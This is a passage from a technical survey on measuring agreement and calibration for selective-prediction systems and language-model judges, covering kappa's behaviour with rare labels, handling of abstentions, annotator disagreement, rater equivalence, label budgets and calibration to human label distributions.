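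Kappa is also low on the withheld scans, so both parts have a lower kappa than the full set even though no label has changed. Much of the full set's kappa of 0.70 came from the difference between the mostly negative group and the mostly positive one, and splitting the scans by confidence removes that contrast from both parts. A fall in kappa after abstention is therefore not evidence that abstention made the answers worse.

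If the radiologist's labels are the standard, 93% is one minus the selective risk and measures how often an accepted answer will match the radiologist's. Kappa measures how well the model separates positive from negative scans within the accepted set. A model that called all 400 scans negative would match the radiologist on 94% of them, one point better than this model, but would have a kappa of 0. This model missed 16 of the 24 positives that the radiologist found among the accepted scans, so a hospital could have a selective risk of 7% and still miss two thirds of the tumours in the scans that no radiologist sees.

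Rao and Callison-Burch trace this behaviour of kappa, known as the kappa paradox, to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. A common remedy is to switch to a statistic that is less sensitive to label frequencies. On the accepted scans, AC1 is 0.92, and Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, is 0.86. All of these statistics are 0.70 on the full set. The higher values on the accepted scans are close to the raw agreement and add little to it. Someone who cares about the rare label learns more from the low kappa, and most from the 16 missed scans.

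When one chatbot wins nearly every comparison, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still have an alpha near zero. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 26 comparisons of answers from Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which all the human raters agreed. People preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of them. Claude Sonnet 3, acting as the judge, chose GPT-3.5 in all 26, so it matched people 92% of the time with an alpha of −0.02. The judge correctly identified the better chatbot overall, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend Randolph's kappa for such lopsided contests. However, it was useless for finding the two cases where Alpaca did better.

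### Abstentions that the statistic hides

The people who supply the reference labels can abstain too. A judge that grades answers against a rubric may return "cannot assess" when an answer contains too little information, and so may the human who checks it. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 items with three possible verdicts ("met", "unmet" and "cannot assess"). The person and the judge each decline to assess 20 items, including 10 that both decline. The three usual ways of handling these verdicts give different results.

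| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items scored | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either side abstained | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping the abstentions gives the accuracy on items that both sides labeled, which is close to the judge's selective accuracy. It equals the accuracy on all items only if abstentions are unrelated to item difficulty, which isn't true of a system designed to abstain when it is unsure. Counting an abstention as "unmet" gives a judge that withholds a verdict the same score as one that confidently rejects the answer. Keeping abstentions as a third label requires the researcher to decide whether "cannot assess" is as far from "met" as "unmet" is, or to accept the software's default.

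Even the first treatment leaves out the cases in which the judge should have abstained and didn't, which matter in selective prediction. It drops 10 of the 80 items the judge decided because the person thought they had too little information for a verdict. If these 10 count as errors, the judge was right on 50 of the 80, or 62.5%, rather than 71%.

Rao and Callison-Burch coded 24 recent papers and systems that use language models as judges or evaluators. The choice of statistic mostly followed the scale of the verdicts. Papers with graded scores, the largest group, tended to report several correlations, and papers with binary or pairwise verdicts reported accuracy, agreement or win rates. The papers handled ties, invalid outputs, refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts differently. Some dropped them and others merged them into a valid label, almost never presenting this as a deliberate choice.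 MT-Bench, an early chatbot benchmark, is one of the clearer cases because it reports agreement both with and without ties. RAGAS, a tool for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, includes "insufficient information" in its prompts but reports no separate result for it.

The survey shows less of a problem with redundant correlations than the paper's argument might suggest, because nearly all the papers that report several of them use graded scores, for which the correlations do differ. The poor reporting of abstentions is more serious, because a kappa from a judge that skipped 2% of items can't be compared with one from a judge that skipped 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch ask for the abstention rate, the coverage and the table of counts to be reported with any kappa, and a validation study already has all three.

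### Items on which people disagree

An agreement figure also averages over easy and contested items. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset of 10,000 sentence pairs in which five people decided whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude Sonnet 3 labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common label counted as its answer. Over all items, people agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.70, and Sonnet agreed with the human majority at 0.72. Sonnet seemed as good as a person on this overall measure, but the comparison gave a different result when the researchers sorted the items by how much the five people agreed.

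| Items | Share | Alpha among people | Alpha, Sonnet and human majority | Raw agreement, Sonnet and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Sonnet looked better than people on items where people disagreed and worse where they agreed. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that the model approximates the human majority. In a simulation with two artificial annotators, even random labels appeared to match the annotators as well as the annotators matched each other, when the annotators disagreed on enough items. When two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is zero, so a third label can't agree with them any less.

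Part of the contrast comes from sorting the items by human agreement. People have an alpha of 1.00 on the unanimous items because those items were chosen for unanimity, and a sixth person would not match the other five every time. The comparison over all items is also uneven, because one column compares single human labels with one another and the other compares a human majority with a machine majority, and majorities are less noisy. But one figure in the table doesn't depend on either comparison. Sonnet gave a different label on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it was 20%. Some of these differences could be mistakes that all five people made, but most are probably the model's mistakes.

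In selective prediction, abstention changes the mixture of unanimous and contested items, which can change overall agreement on its own. Suppose a system accepts a set in which 80% of the items are unanimous, 15% have one dissenter and 5% are more contested, and its agreement within each group stays at the values in the table. Overall agreement then rises from 82% to 86% because the accepted items are easier, even though the system is no more likely than before to match people on any given kind of item. Elangovan and colleagues propose reporting agreement separately for unanimous and contested items, which would show this but requires at least three labels per item.

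### One rater or the majority

So far the human side of the comparison has mostly been a majority vote. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that it is usually better to score a classifier against one rater at a time and average the results. In their example, a company wants to find comments that break its rules. Missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag seems worse than missing one that 60% would flag, but a majority vote counts the two mistakes equally.

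The choice of agreement statistic can change which of two classifiers scores higher. In a set of ten comments, for example, 90% of raters might agree on each of five clear comments and 60% on each of five borderline ones. Classifier A differs from the majority on one clear comment, and classifier B differs on two borderline ones. The last three rows of the table assume that human raters judge each comment independently.

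| | Match with the majority of all raters | Average match with a single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 67% |
| Classifier B | 80% | 71% |
| One person | 75% | 67% |
| Majority of three people | 81% | 70.4% |
| Majority of five people | 83.7% | 71.5% |

A does better than B and better than a panel of five people when scored against the majority, but no better than one randomly chosen person when scored against single raters. B does better than a panel of three when scored against single raters. Single-rater scores have a lower ceiling, 75% here, because no single label can match every rater when raters disagree. This makes the scores hard to judge on their own, so Resnick and colleagues convert them into rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the classifier. A's rater equivalence is one and B's is five. The figure depends on how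 the panel combines its labels, since a poor method weakens the panel and makes the classifier look better.

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against a single rater if there is no objectively right answer, or if mistakes on obvious items do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. Otherwise, the classifier should be scored against the real outcome, such as a biopsy result. They prove that when this outcome is unavailable, no panel size guarantees the right score. A single rater may even rank two classifiers correctly when a panel of three ranks them incorrectly.

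This combination of conditions is usual in selective prediction, although Resnick and colleagues consider it uncommon in practice. Selective risk counts every wrong answer equally, however obvious the item, and requires each answer to be either right or wrong. Resnick and colleagues find no justified method for this situation when only human labels are available, so estimating selective risk also requires either some verified outcomes or an assumption about shared errors.

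### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model's labels are good enough to use in place of another person's. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, on each item, how well the model's label and the left-out person's label match those of the remaining annotators. The model and the person are each scored by the share of items on which they do at least as well as the other, so ties count for both. The model "wins" against that person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. After a correction for testing several annotators, the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

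The result depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. Suppose that over 100 items the model matches the others better than the left-out person does on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The model then scores 0.88 and the person 0.92. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the model doesn't win, since the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it wins with a p-value below 0.001, even though it did worse than the person on more items than it did better. A pass therefore means that the model isn't worse than a typical annotator by more than $\varepsilon$.

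Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one combination passed. This count is generous because trying many combinations makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to data in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether the replacement lowers agreement within the panel by no more than a small amount. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

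Both tests compare the model with the other annotators, so mistakes it shares with them help it pass. Passing therefore means little if the annotators are poor. The A/B-testing practitioners in Dooskin's study were right less than half the time, and a model could pass by repeating their errors. A model that passes as a judge may also make its mistakes on the most confident answers, where they most distort a test of confidence scores. For a selective system, the test should at least use accepted items.

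### Strict and lenient experts

Even trained experts can have different standards, and the apparent error rate then depends on who the raters are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the patient's last message, and had four language models respond. A good response would acknowledge that information was missing, or ask for it, rather than give a confident answer. The same four models then judged the responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, also judged a sample of 50 responses without seeing which model had written each one.

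| | Responses judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. Whether language-model judges are too lenient about medical safety therefore depends largely on which clinician is right, and the study has no outcome that could show which one is.

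A majority vote of the three physicians doesn't settle it either, because Afrasyab and the stricter clinician gave the same verdict on 47 of the 50 responses, so the third physician could decide at most three. Afrasyab discloses this and treats the majority as a secondary reference. The two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of responses, with a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab attributes part of the low kappa to the high share of "appropriate" labels, but AC1, which should largely remove that effect, is still only 0.50 because the clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the responses.

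The average pair of judges agreed on 88% of verdicts, more than the clinicians did. A natural rule for abstaining is to accept only the judges' unanimous verdicts. A system using this rule would have decided 37 of the 50 cases. By the stricter clinician's labels, 8 of those verdicts were wrong, a selective risk of 22%. By the other clinician's labels, 5 were wrong, or 14%. In every error, all four judges had called the response appropriate and the clinician had not.

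The choice of judge also mattered. GPT-5.5 judged its own answers overconfident in 14% of cases, while the other three models judged them overconfident in 30%. Some of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 judges every model more leniently. The part specific to its own answers is about ten points, which isn't statistically significant on its own.

The sample has only 50 responses to 33 different prompts, and 14 of those prompts were still answerable after the automatic deletion. The gap between the judges and the physicians' majority was 29 points on the 28 responses for which Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, compared with 21 points overall. The prompts that remained answerable therefore don't seem to explain the leniency.

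### How many labels are enough

Human labels are expensive, and evaluating a selective system takes more of them than its total number of cases suggests. If the true agreement on accepted items is 93%, 400 labels on those items give a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and 100 labels give about five. But at 40% coverage, if 100 labels are spread at random over all items, only about 40 fall on accepted ones, and the margin grows to about eight points. With that margin, an estimated selective risk of 7% is consistent with a true risk anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate. Labels meant for estimating selective risk should therefore come from the accepted items.

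Kappa needs even more data when one label is rare. With 100 accepted scans in the proportions used earlier, the model and the radiologist agree on two positives, and kappa is 0.33. If the model had caught one more of the positives it missed, kappa would be 0.47, and if it had missed one more, 0.16. Agreement would have changed by only one percentage point in either case. Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because one mistake by a judge can make its verdicts wrong on every criterion it grades for the same answer. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise computing margins of error by resampling whole answers instead of single verdicts, as Afrasyab did with prompts.

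Researchers have tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by selecting which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores over a whole dataset when people can label only 5 to 50 items. Other language models can score every item cheaply, so the judge's correlation with those models is known for the full dataset. The method draws 20 random subsets, calculates the same correlation on each, and sends people the subset whose correlation is closest to the full-dataset value. The researchers hope that this subset is also typical of how the judge agrees with people.

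Over 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, this method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it reached the same error with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical dataset it would have saved 25 labels, or $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. When errors were averaged over 40 repetitions, the method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons. But a real project labels one subset once, and in single repetitions the method won only 53.8% of the time. With 50 labels, it won less than half of the single repetitions for two of the four statistics. Since the average error still fell, the method probably helps more by avoiding unusually bad samples than by improving typical ones.

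The method also assumes that a subset's error in model-to-model agreement is a good guide to its error in human-model agreement. Unell and colleagues expect the method to do worse than random selection where this assumption fails, and their own checks support this. Nobody can tell in advance whether the assumption will hold for a new dataset. Unell and colleagues also warn against confusing a judge's agreement with its accuracy, which the method doesn't estimate.

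Another way to save labels is to let a judge mark all the answers and use a small human sample to correct its bias. People mark a random selection of the answers, and the researcher adjusts the judge's overall average by the difference between their verdicts and the judge's on that selection. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were smaller than this limit.

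The two-label case shows where the limit comes from. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts and the best weighting of them, $n$ human labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\phi^2}$$

labels without a judge. Suppose the model is right on 90% of answers and the judge marks 90% of them correctly. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are rejections of right answers, because then everything it accepts really is right. In that case $\phi^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. If the judge's mistakes fall equally on right and wrong answers, it is worth only 1.25. A better judge escapes the limit. One that marks 97% of the same answers correctly makes each label worth between 3.1 and 3.9, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes.

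The better a selective system works, the fewer human labels a judge can save in checking it. The system accepts the answers it is most likely to get right, so the judge has to be more accurate on them than it would need to be on the full set. Suppose the accepted answers are 98% right and the judge still marks 97% of them correctly. The judge was far more accurate than the model on the full set, but it is slightly less accurate than the model on the accepted answers. Each human label is now worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge.

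## Calibration when annotators disagree

Collecting more labels per item makes the reference label more reliable only if the item has one right answer. On some items, competent people still disagree no matter how many of them label the item. In ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences, one pair is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing." Thirty-five people decided that the first sentence implies the second, 34 that it contradicts it, and 31 that it does neither. A vote makes "implies" the reference label, though 65 of the 100 people didn't choose it. A model that answers "implies" matches the reference, but it shouldn't be highly confident.

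### A 60/40 split on every item

Suppose annotators split 60/40 on every item in a two-label dataset. Two models both give the majority answer every time, one with a confidence of 0.6 and the other with a confidence of 1.0. Both are always right when scored against majority labels, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $|1 - 0.6| = 0.4$ for the 0.6 model and zero for the 1.0 model. Both are right 60% of the time when scored against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, so the ECE is zero for the 0.6 model and 0.4 for the 1.0 model.

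With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the model that reports 1.0 confidence answers everything and the model that reports 0.6 answers nothing. When scored against majority labels, the first model has full coverage and no selective risk, even though 40% of people would dispute each of its answers.

The size of the error also depends on how many people label each item. The majority vote of three people drawn from a population that splits 60/40 matches the population's preferred answer 64.8% of the time, so a model with 0.6 confidence in that answer has an error of about 0.05. With five people per item the error is 0.08, and with 100 it is 0.38. A model whose confidence exactly matches the population's split therefore looks worse calibrated as the number of labels per item grows.

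### Measuring the distance from people's labels

Baan and colleagues start from a requirement: a classifier that gives every label the share of people who choose it should count as perfectly calibrated. Measured against majority labels, it doesn't. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every confidence bin, while its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree. If $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of people who give item $x$ the label $c$, its error works out as

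$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_c \pi_c(x_i),$$

or one minus the average share of the majority label. The classifier could reach zero only by claiming that everyone agrees.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities $f(x)$ with the human shares on each item instead. Their strictest measure is the distribution calibration error,

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)|,$$

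which is zero only if every probability matches. Another measure subtracts the entropy of the human labels from the entropy of the model's probabilities, which shows whether the model is more or less certain than people are. Their ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do. On a 60/40 item, the 1.0 model has a DistCE of 0.4 and the right order, but it is far too certain. A model that gives the majority answer 0.4 and the other answer 0.6 has no entropy error at all, although it prefers the wrong label, and its DistCE is 0.2.

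They tested these measures on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items with RoBERTa, a language model they trained to classify sentence pairs. RoBERTa matched the majority label on 74% of items and had an ECE of 0.14. The classifier that reproduced the human shares exactly was worse calibrated by this measure, with an ECE of 0.25, which by the formula above means that the majority's average share was 75%. A typical dataset would probably give a smaller error, because the builders of ChaosNLI picked items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

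Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T=2$, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had errors near zero. The same temperature applies to every prediction, so it also flattened those that already matched people well. On average, RoBERTa went from more certain than people to less certain. The team chose the temperature on the test data to show the method at its best.

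To see what a good result would look like, they built two artificial classifiers from random sets of 20 votes per item. The two had almost identical distributions of DistCE, with a total variation distance of 0.02 (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). The distance between RoBERTa's distribution and those of the artificial classifiers was 0.50, or 0.45 after temperature scaling. Each set of 20 votes came from the 100 that served as the standard, which gives the artificial classifiers a slight advantage, but one far too small to explain the gap.

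The conflict also affects the choice between trained models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one classifier on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each label. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 76.9% and 77.8%. The ECE, measured against majority labels, was 0.036 for the first classifier and 0.098 for the second. But the second classifier's probabilities were much closer to the annotators' shares, with a squared error of 0.079 instead of 0.118. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked the model that represents people's opinions less well.

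### Calibration to a randomly drawn annotator

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the critique of majority labels but keep ECE. They change the reference. For each item they draw a label $\tilde Y$ from the annotators' distribution, and they call a model calibrated if

$$\Pr(\tilde Y = \hat Y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

To measure the error, they draw a label for every item, compute ordinary ECE, and average it over 100 draws. They call $\tilde Y$ the "true label", which is confusing because it is one person's opinion and may be mistaken.

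Baan and colleagues object to ECE because disputed items have no single correct label to check against. Tao and colleagues reply that ECE has a practical meaning when the reference is a label drawn from the annotators, because it then measures the overconfidence a user would experience when comparing answers with one person's judgment. A dataset with one label per item, from randomly assigned annotators, is enough to measure this.

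ECE with a drawn label still averages over items, so errors can cancel. Suppose people agree unanimously on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest, and a model always gives the majority answer with a confidence of 0.8. A random annotator agrees with it 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its DistCE is 0.2 on every item, and no confidence threshold could separate the disputed items from the clear ones. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the squared error and the log loss against the full distribution, where such errors can't cancel.

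Their theory concerns whether majority labels raise or lower the temperature fitted by temperature scaling. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on an item and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.9. Reducing this to 0.6 takes a temperature of about 5.4. But if the reference is the majority label, the model's answer counts as right, and the fit improves as the temperature falls toward zero and the confidence rises toward 1. Disputed items therefore lower the fitted temperature when they should raise it. In a small simulation with one group of items split 70/30, temperature scaling reduced the error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error against drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

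Another result is that the gap between confidence and the annotators' shares grows with disagreement, assuming the model's confidence stays about the same. A remark in the paper's appendix wrongly states that the gap would grow even faster if the model were less confident on disputed items. Lower confidence would bring the model closer to the annotators' lower shares. The average measured gap on images rose from about 2% where people nearly all agreed to about 18% where they disagreed most.

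The corrections leave the model itself unchanged and adjust only its scores. The simplest one chooses the temperature that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\hat\pi_k(x_i)\,\log p_k(x_i;T),$$

where $\hat\pi_k(x_i)$ is the observed share of label $k$ and $p_k(x_i;T)$ is the model's probability for it at temperature $T$. A cheaper version replaces the shares with one randomly chosen annotator's label per item. "Dirichlet-Soft" fits a full matrix in place of one temperature, so it can correct for particular pairs of labels that people confuse. The last method needs only majority labels. It calculates how far the model's confidence in those labels falls short of 1 on average, and spreads that amount of probability evenly over all the labels to make an artificial target.

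The table gives the ECE against drawn labels, in percent, for five of the eight combinations of data and model. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain skin images, and their annotators are simulated.

| Data and model | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from label shares | Temperature from one label per item | Dirichlet-Soft | Temperature from artificial target |
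|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 | 6.32 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |

Across all eight combinations, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55–87% compared with temperature scaling on majority labels. The improvement comes from the target, not the extra flexibility. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same matrix to majority labels, the error was 4.46% on the CIFAR-10H model and 11.55% on the ChaosNLI one, worse than with a single temperature. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) likewise found that, for ratings of cyberbullying severity, a 12-number correction fitted to label shares produced most of the improvement. The distance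 from the annotators' distribution was 0.233 with that correction, and training on the distributions as well lowered it only to 0.228.

One label per item is enough here because the method estimates a single number from thousands of labels, so the noise in individual labels averages out. One label still doesn't show how people would divide on that item. The artificial target is riskier. On ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16 it barely helped, because the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the annotators disagreed.

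In selective prediction, a better temperature hardly changes the order in which the system accepts answers. It mainly helps users who read a threshold of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct, rather than those who choose the threshold on labelled data.

### Whether label shares are the right target

Both groups treat the frequency of each label among annotators as the confidence a model should have in it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the data are genuinely uncertain, the annotation distribution is itself the correct target. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead assumes, as the Dawid–Skene model does, that each item has one true label, which the annotators report unreliably.

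The choice between these assumptions can greatly change the right confidence. Suppose 100 people split 60/40 on an item. If the item is ambiguous, 0.6 is the right confidence that another person will agree with the majority. Suppose instead that the item has one right answer, that each person independently finds it with probability 0.6, and that the two labels were equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of the majority label are then $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, so the right confidence in that label is 99.97%. If every item splits about 60/40, the label counts fit both assumptions equally well, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the task.

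Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene model to DICES-350, a set of conversations that more than 100 people each rated as safe or unsafe. The model was more than 99% certain of its label on 98% of the conversations. With ten ratings per conversation, its estimates were 13 times as far as the raw counts from the shares of safe and unsafe ratings in the full pool. Kohli counts this as a loss of information, which is fair if people differ about what is safe. For a question with a factual answer, the same certainty could be what the user needs.

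Diagnosis is closer to the factual case, which weakens half of the evidence from Tao and colleagues. For ISIC 2019, they gave each image a consensus diagnosis and simulated nine dermatologists who depart from it at fixed rates, regardless of the image. A simulated reader labels a melanoma correctly 73% of the time and calls it a harmless mole 14% of the time. If the consensus is correct, those departures are mistakes. A patient wants to know the chance that a biopsy would show melanoma, not the chance that another dermatologist would diagnose it. Nine independent readers who are each 75% accurate on a two-label task have a correct majority 95% of the time, so a confidence of 0.75 in the majority label would be far too low. The large errors that majority-label calibration shows on the skin images therefore depend on using dermatologists' rate of agreement as the target for confidence, which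 many clinical users wouldn't choose.

Some disagreement comes from careless mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four trained annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons. By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The items still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so much of the disagreement was real.

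In one of these items, a text states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the annotators had to judge the claim that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text neither implies nor contradicts the claim, a third that it implies the claim, and a fourth that it contradicts the claim. The third and fourth later withdrew their labels. To match the share of annotators who chose "neither", a model would need a confidence of 0.5 in that answer before the withdrawals and 1 after them.

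A label that few people choose isn't necessarily an error. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd-workers had chosen them, only 35 of the top 100 were errors. Sorting by the verdicts of the other three trained annotators put 47 errors in the top 100. The researchers conclude that a few trained people detect errors better than a large crowd, but the comparison favours the trained annotators because labels counted as errors when these same annotators withdrew their own labels.

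Missing expertise is harder to detect because people who lack it may stand by their answers. A model calibrated to the share of Dooskin's A/B-testing practitioners who chose each label would correctly estimate how many of them agree with its answer, but a user could learn almost nothing from that estimate about which web page will win.

The pool of annotators may also combine groups with different standards, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. A 60/40 split can arise from two groups that are each unanimous. A confidence of 0.6 then fits neither group, because everyone in one considers the answer right and everyone in the other considers it wrong.

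### How noisy a small set of labels is

Even when label shares are the right target, most datasets have too few labels per item to estimate them. The table shows what happens when annotators are drawn at random from a population that splits 60/40 on an item, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| Labels per item | Average error in the estimated share | Chance that the vote picks the less popular answer | Chance that all labels agree |
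|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 32% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 19% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2% | under 0.01% |

With three labels per item, more than a quarter of these heavily disputed items look unanimous. With five, a model that outputs exactly 0.6 would have an average DistCE of 0.17 from sampling noise alone. RoBERTa's average error against 100 labels was 0.26, so with only five labels per item, it would have been hard to tell the model's error from the noise.

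This noise has no consistent direction, so it largely cancels when a researcher fits one temperature or computes the average agreement in a large confidence bin. It doesn't cancel when the researcher wants to find out which items people dispute. Kohli measured disagreement on each ChaosNLI item by the entropy of its labels, and compared estimates from random subsets with the value from all 100 labels. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20.

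The same difference appeared in training. Replacing majority labels with three labels per item reduced the model's overall distance from the human distribution by 81% as much as using 100 labels did. But three labels gave only 51% of the 100-label improvement in how well the model's uncertainty tracked disagreement across items, while 20 labels gave 89%. These figures may be optimistic, because Kohli used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) studied a related quantity, the polarization of annotators, and also found little gain beyond about 20 labels per item.

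Researchers with a fixed budget therefore have to decide what they are estimating before they collect labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes recovering a hidden true label from matching a human distribution, and notes that the best split between more items and more labels per item depends on the objective. Spreading single labels over many items makes sense for setting a temperature. Measuring DistCE requires many labels per item, although a small test set may be enough.

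### When a majority label is good enough

The majority label remains adequate when annotators nearly always agree. Replacing it with a random annotator's label changes the expected score of the model's answer on any item by at most one minus the majority's share. The measured selective risk, and the accuracy in each confidence bin, can therefore change by at most the average of that amount over the answers being measured. If the majority's share averages 98% on the accepted answers, the selective risk changes by at most two percentage points, which is negligible for a system with a target risk of 20% but not for one with a target of 1%.

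A majority label is also the better reference when the item has one right answer and the annotators are competent and mostly make independent mistakes, because the vote removes errors that label shares would preserve. The majority label is the right reference by definition when a panel's vote will decide the real case, as when three moderators vote on whether to remove a comment. The reference should then be the vote of three people, since a larger panel would settle close cases more consistently than three moderators would.

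## Whether model confidence follows annotator agreement

A model can be well calibrated on average without being less confident about items that annotators disagree on. If so, no confidence threshold can separate those items from the rest. Researchers who compared confidence with agreement on each item got conflicting results, partly because they used "confidence" to mean different quantities.

### The conflicting correlations

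Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained text classifiers on one aggregated label per post, with no information about how many annotators had agreed. The classifiers were less confident on posts that the annotators disagreed about. The Pearson correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who chose the majority label was 0.44 for offensive tweets, 0.37 for posts rated on whether the writer meant to offend, and 0.45 for hate speech.

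More recent models showed no such link on a different task. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had six models sort 498 requests into three classes of politeness. Five people had already scored each request from 1 to 25, and Ibrahim and Zaki used the standard deviation of those scores to measure disagreement. Five of the models were general language models that stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The sixth, a commercial system called Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for every permitted answer instead of writing text. The Spearman correlations between confidence and disagreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, so the models were, if anything, slightly more confident where people's scores differed more.

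Jev classified about 61% of all the requests correctly. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on a fifth of them, and it classified 90% of those correctly. A confidence score can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones even when it does not match disagreement among annotators.

Two other studies also trained classifiers on majority labels, as Anand and colleagues did, but found at most a weak link between confidence and annotator agreement. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) plotted a hate-speech classifier's confidence and found it mostly near the maximum, whether or not the annotators had disagreed. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* found a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.12 between confidence and annotator disagreement on 9,553 cyberbullying comments.

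| Study | Trained on the task's labels | Confidence | Disagreement | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Yes | Probability of the reference label, averaged over training | Share of annotators outside the majority | 0.37 to 0.45 in size |
| Khurana and colleagues | Yes | Probability of the predicted label | Any dissenting annotator | Little difference |
| *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* | Yes | Probability of the predicted label | Entropy of five labels | About 0.12 in size |
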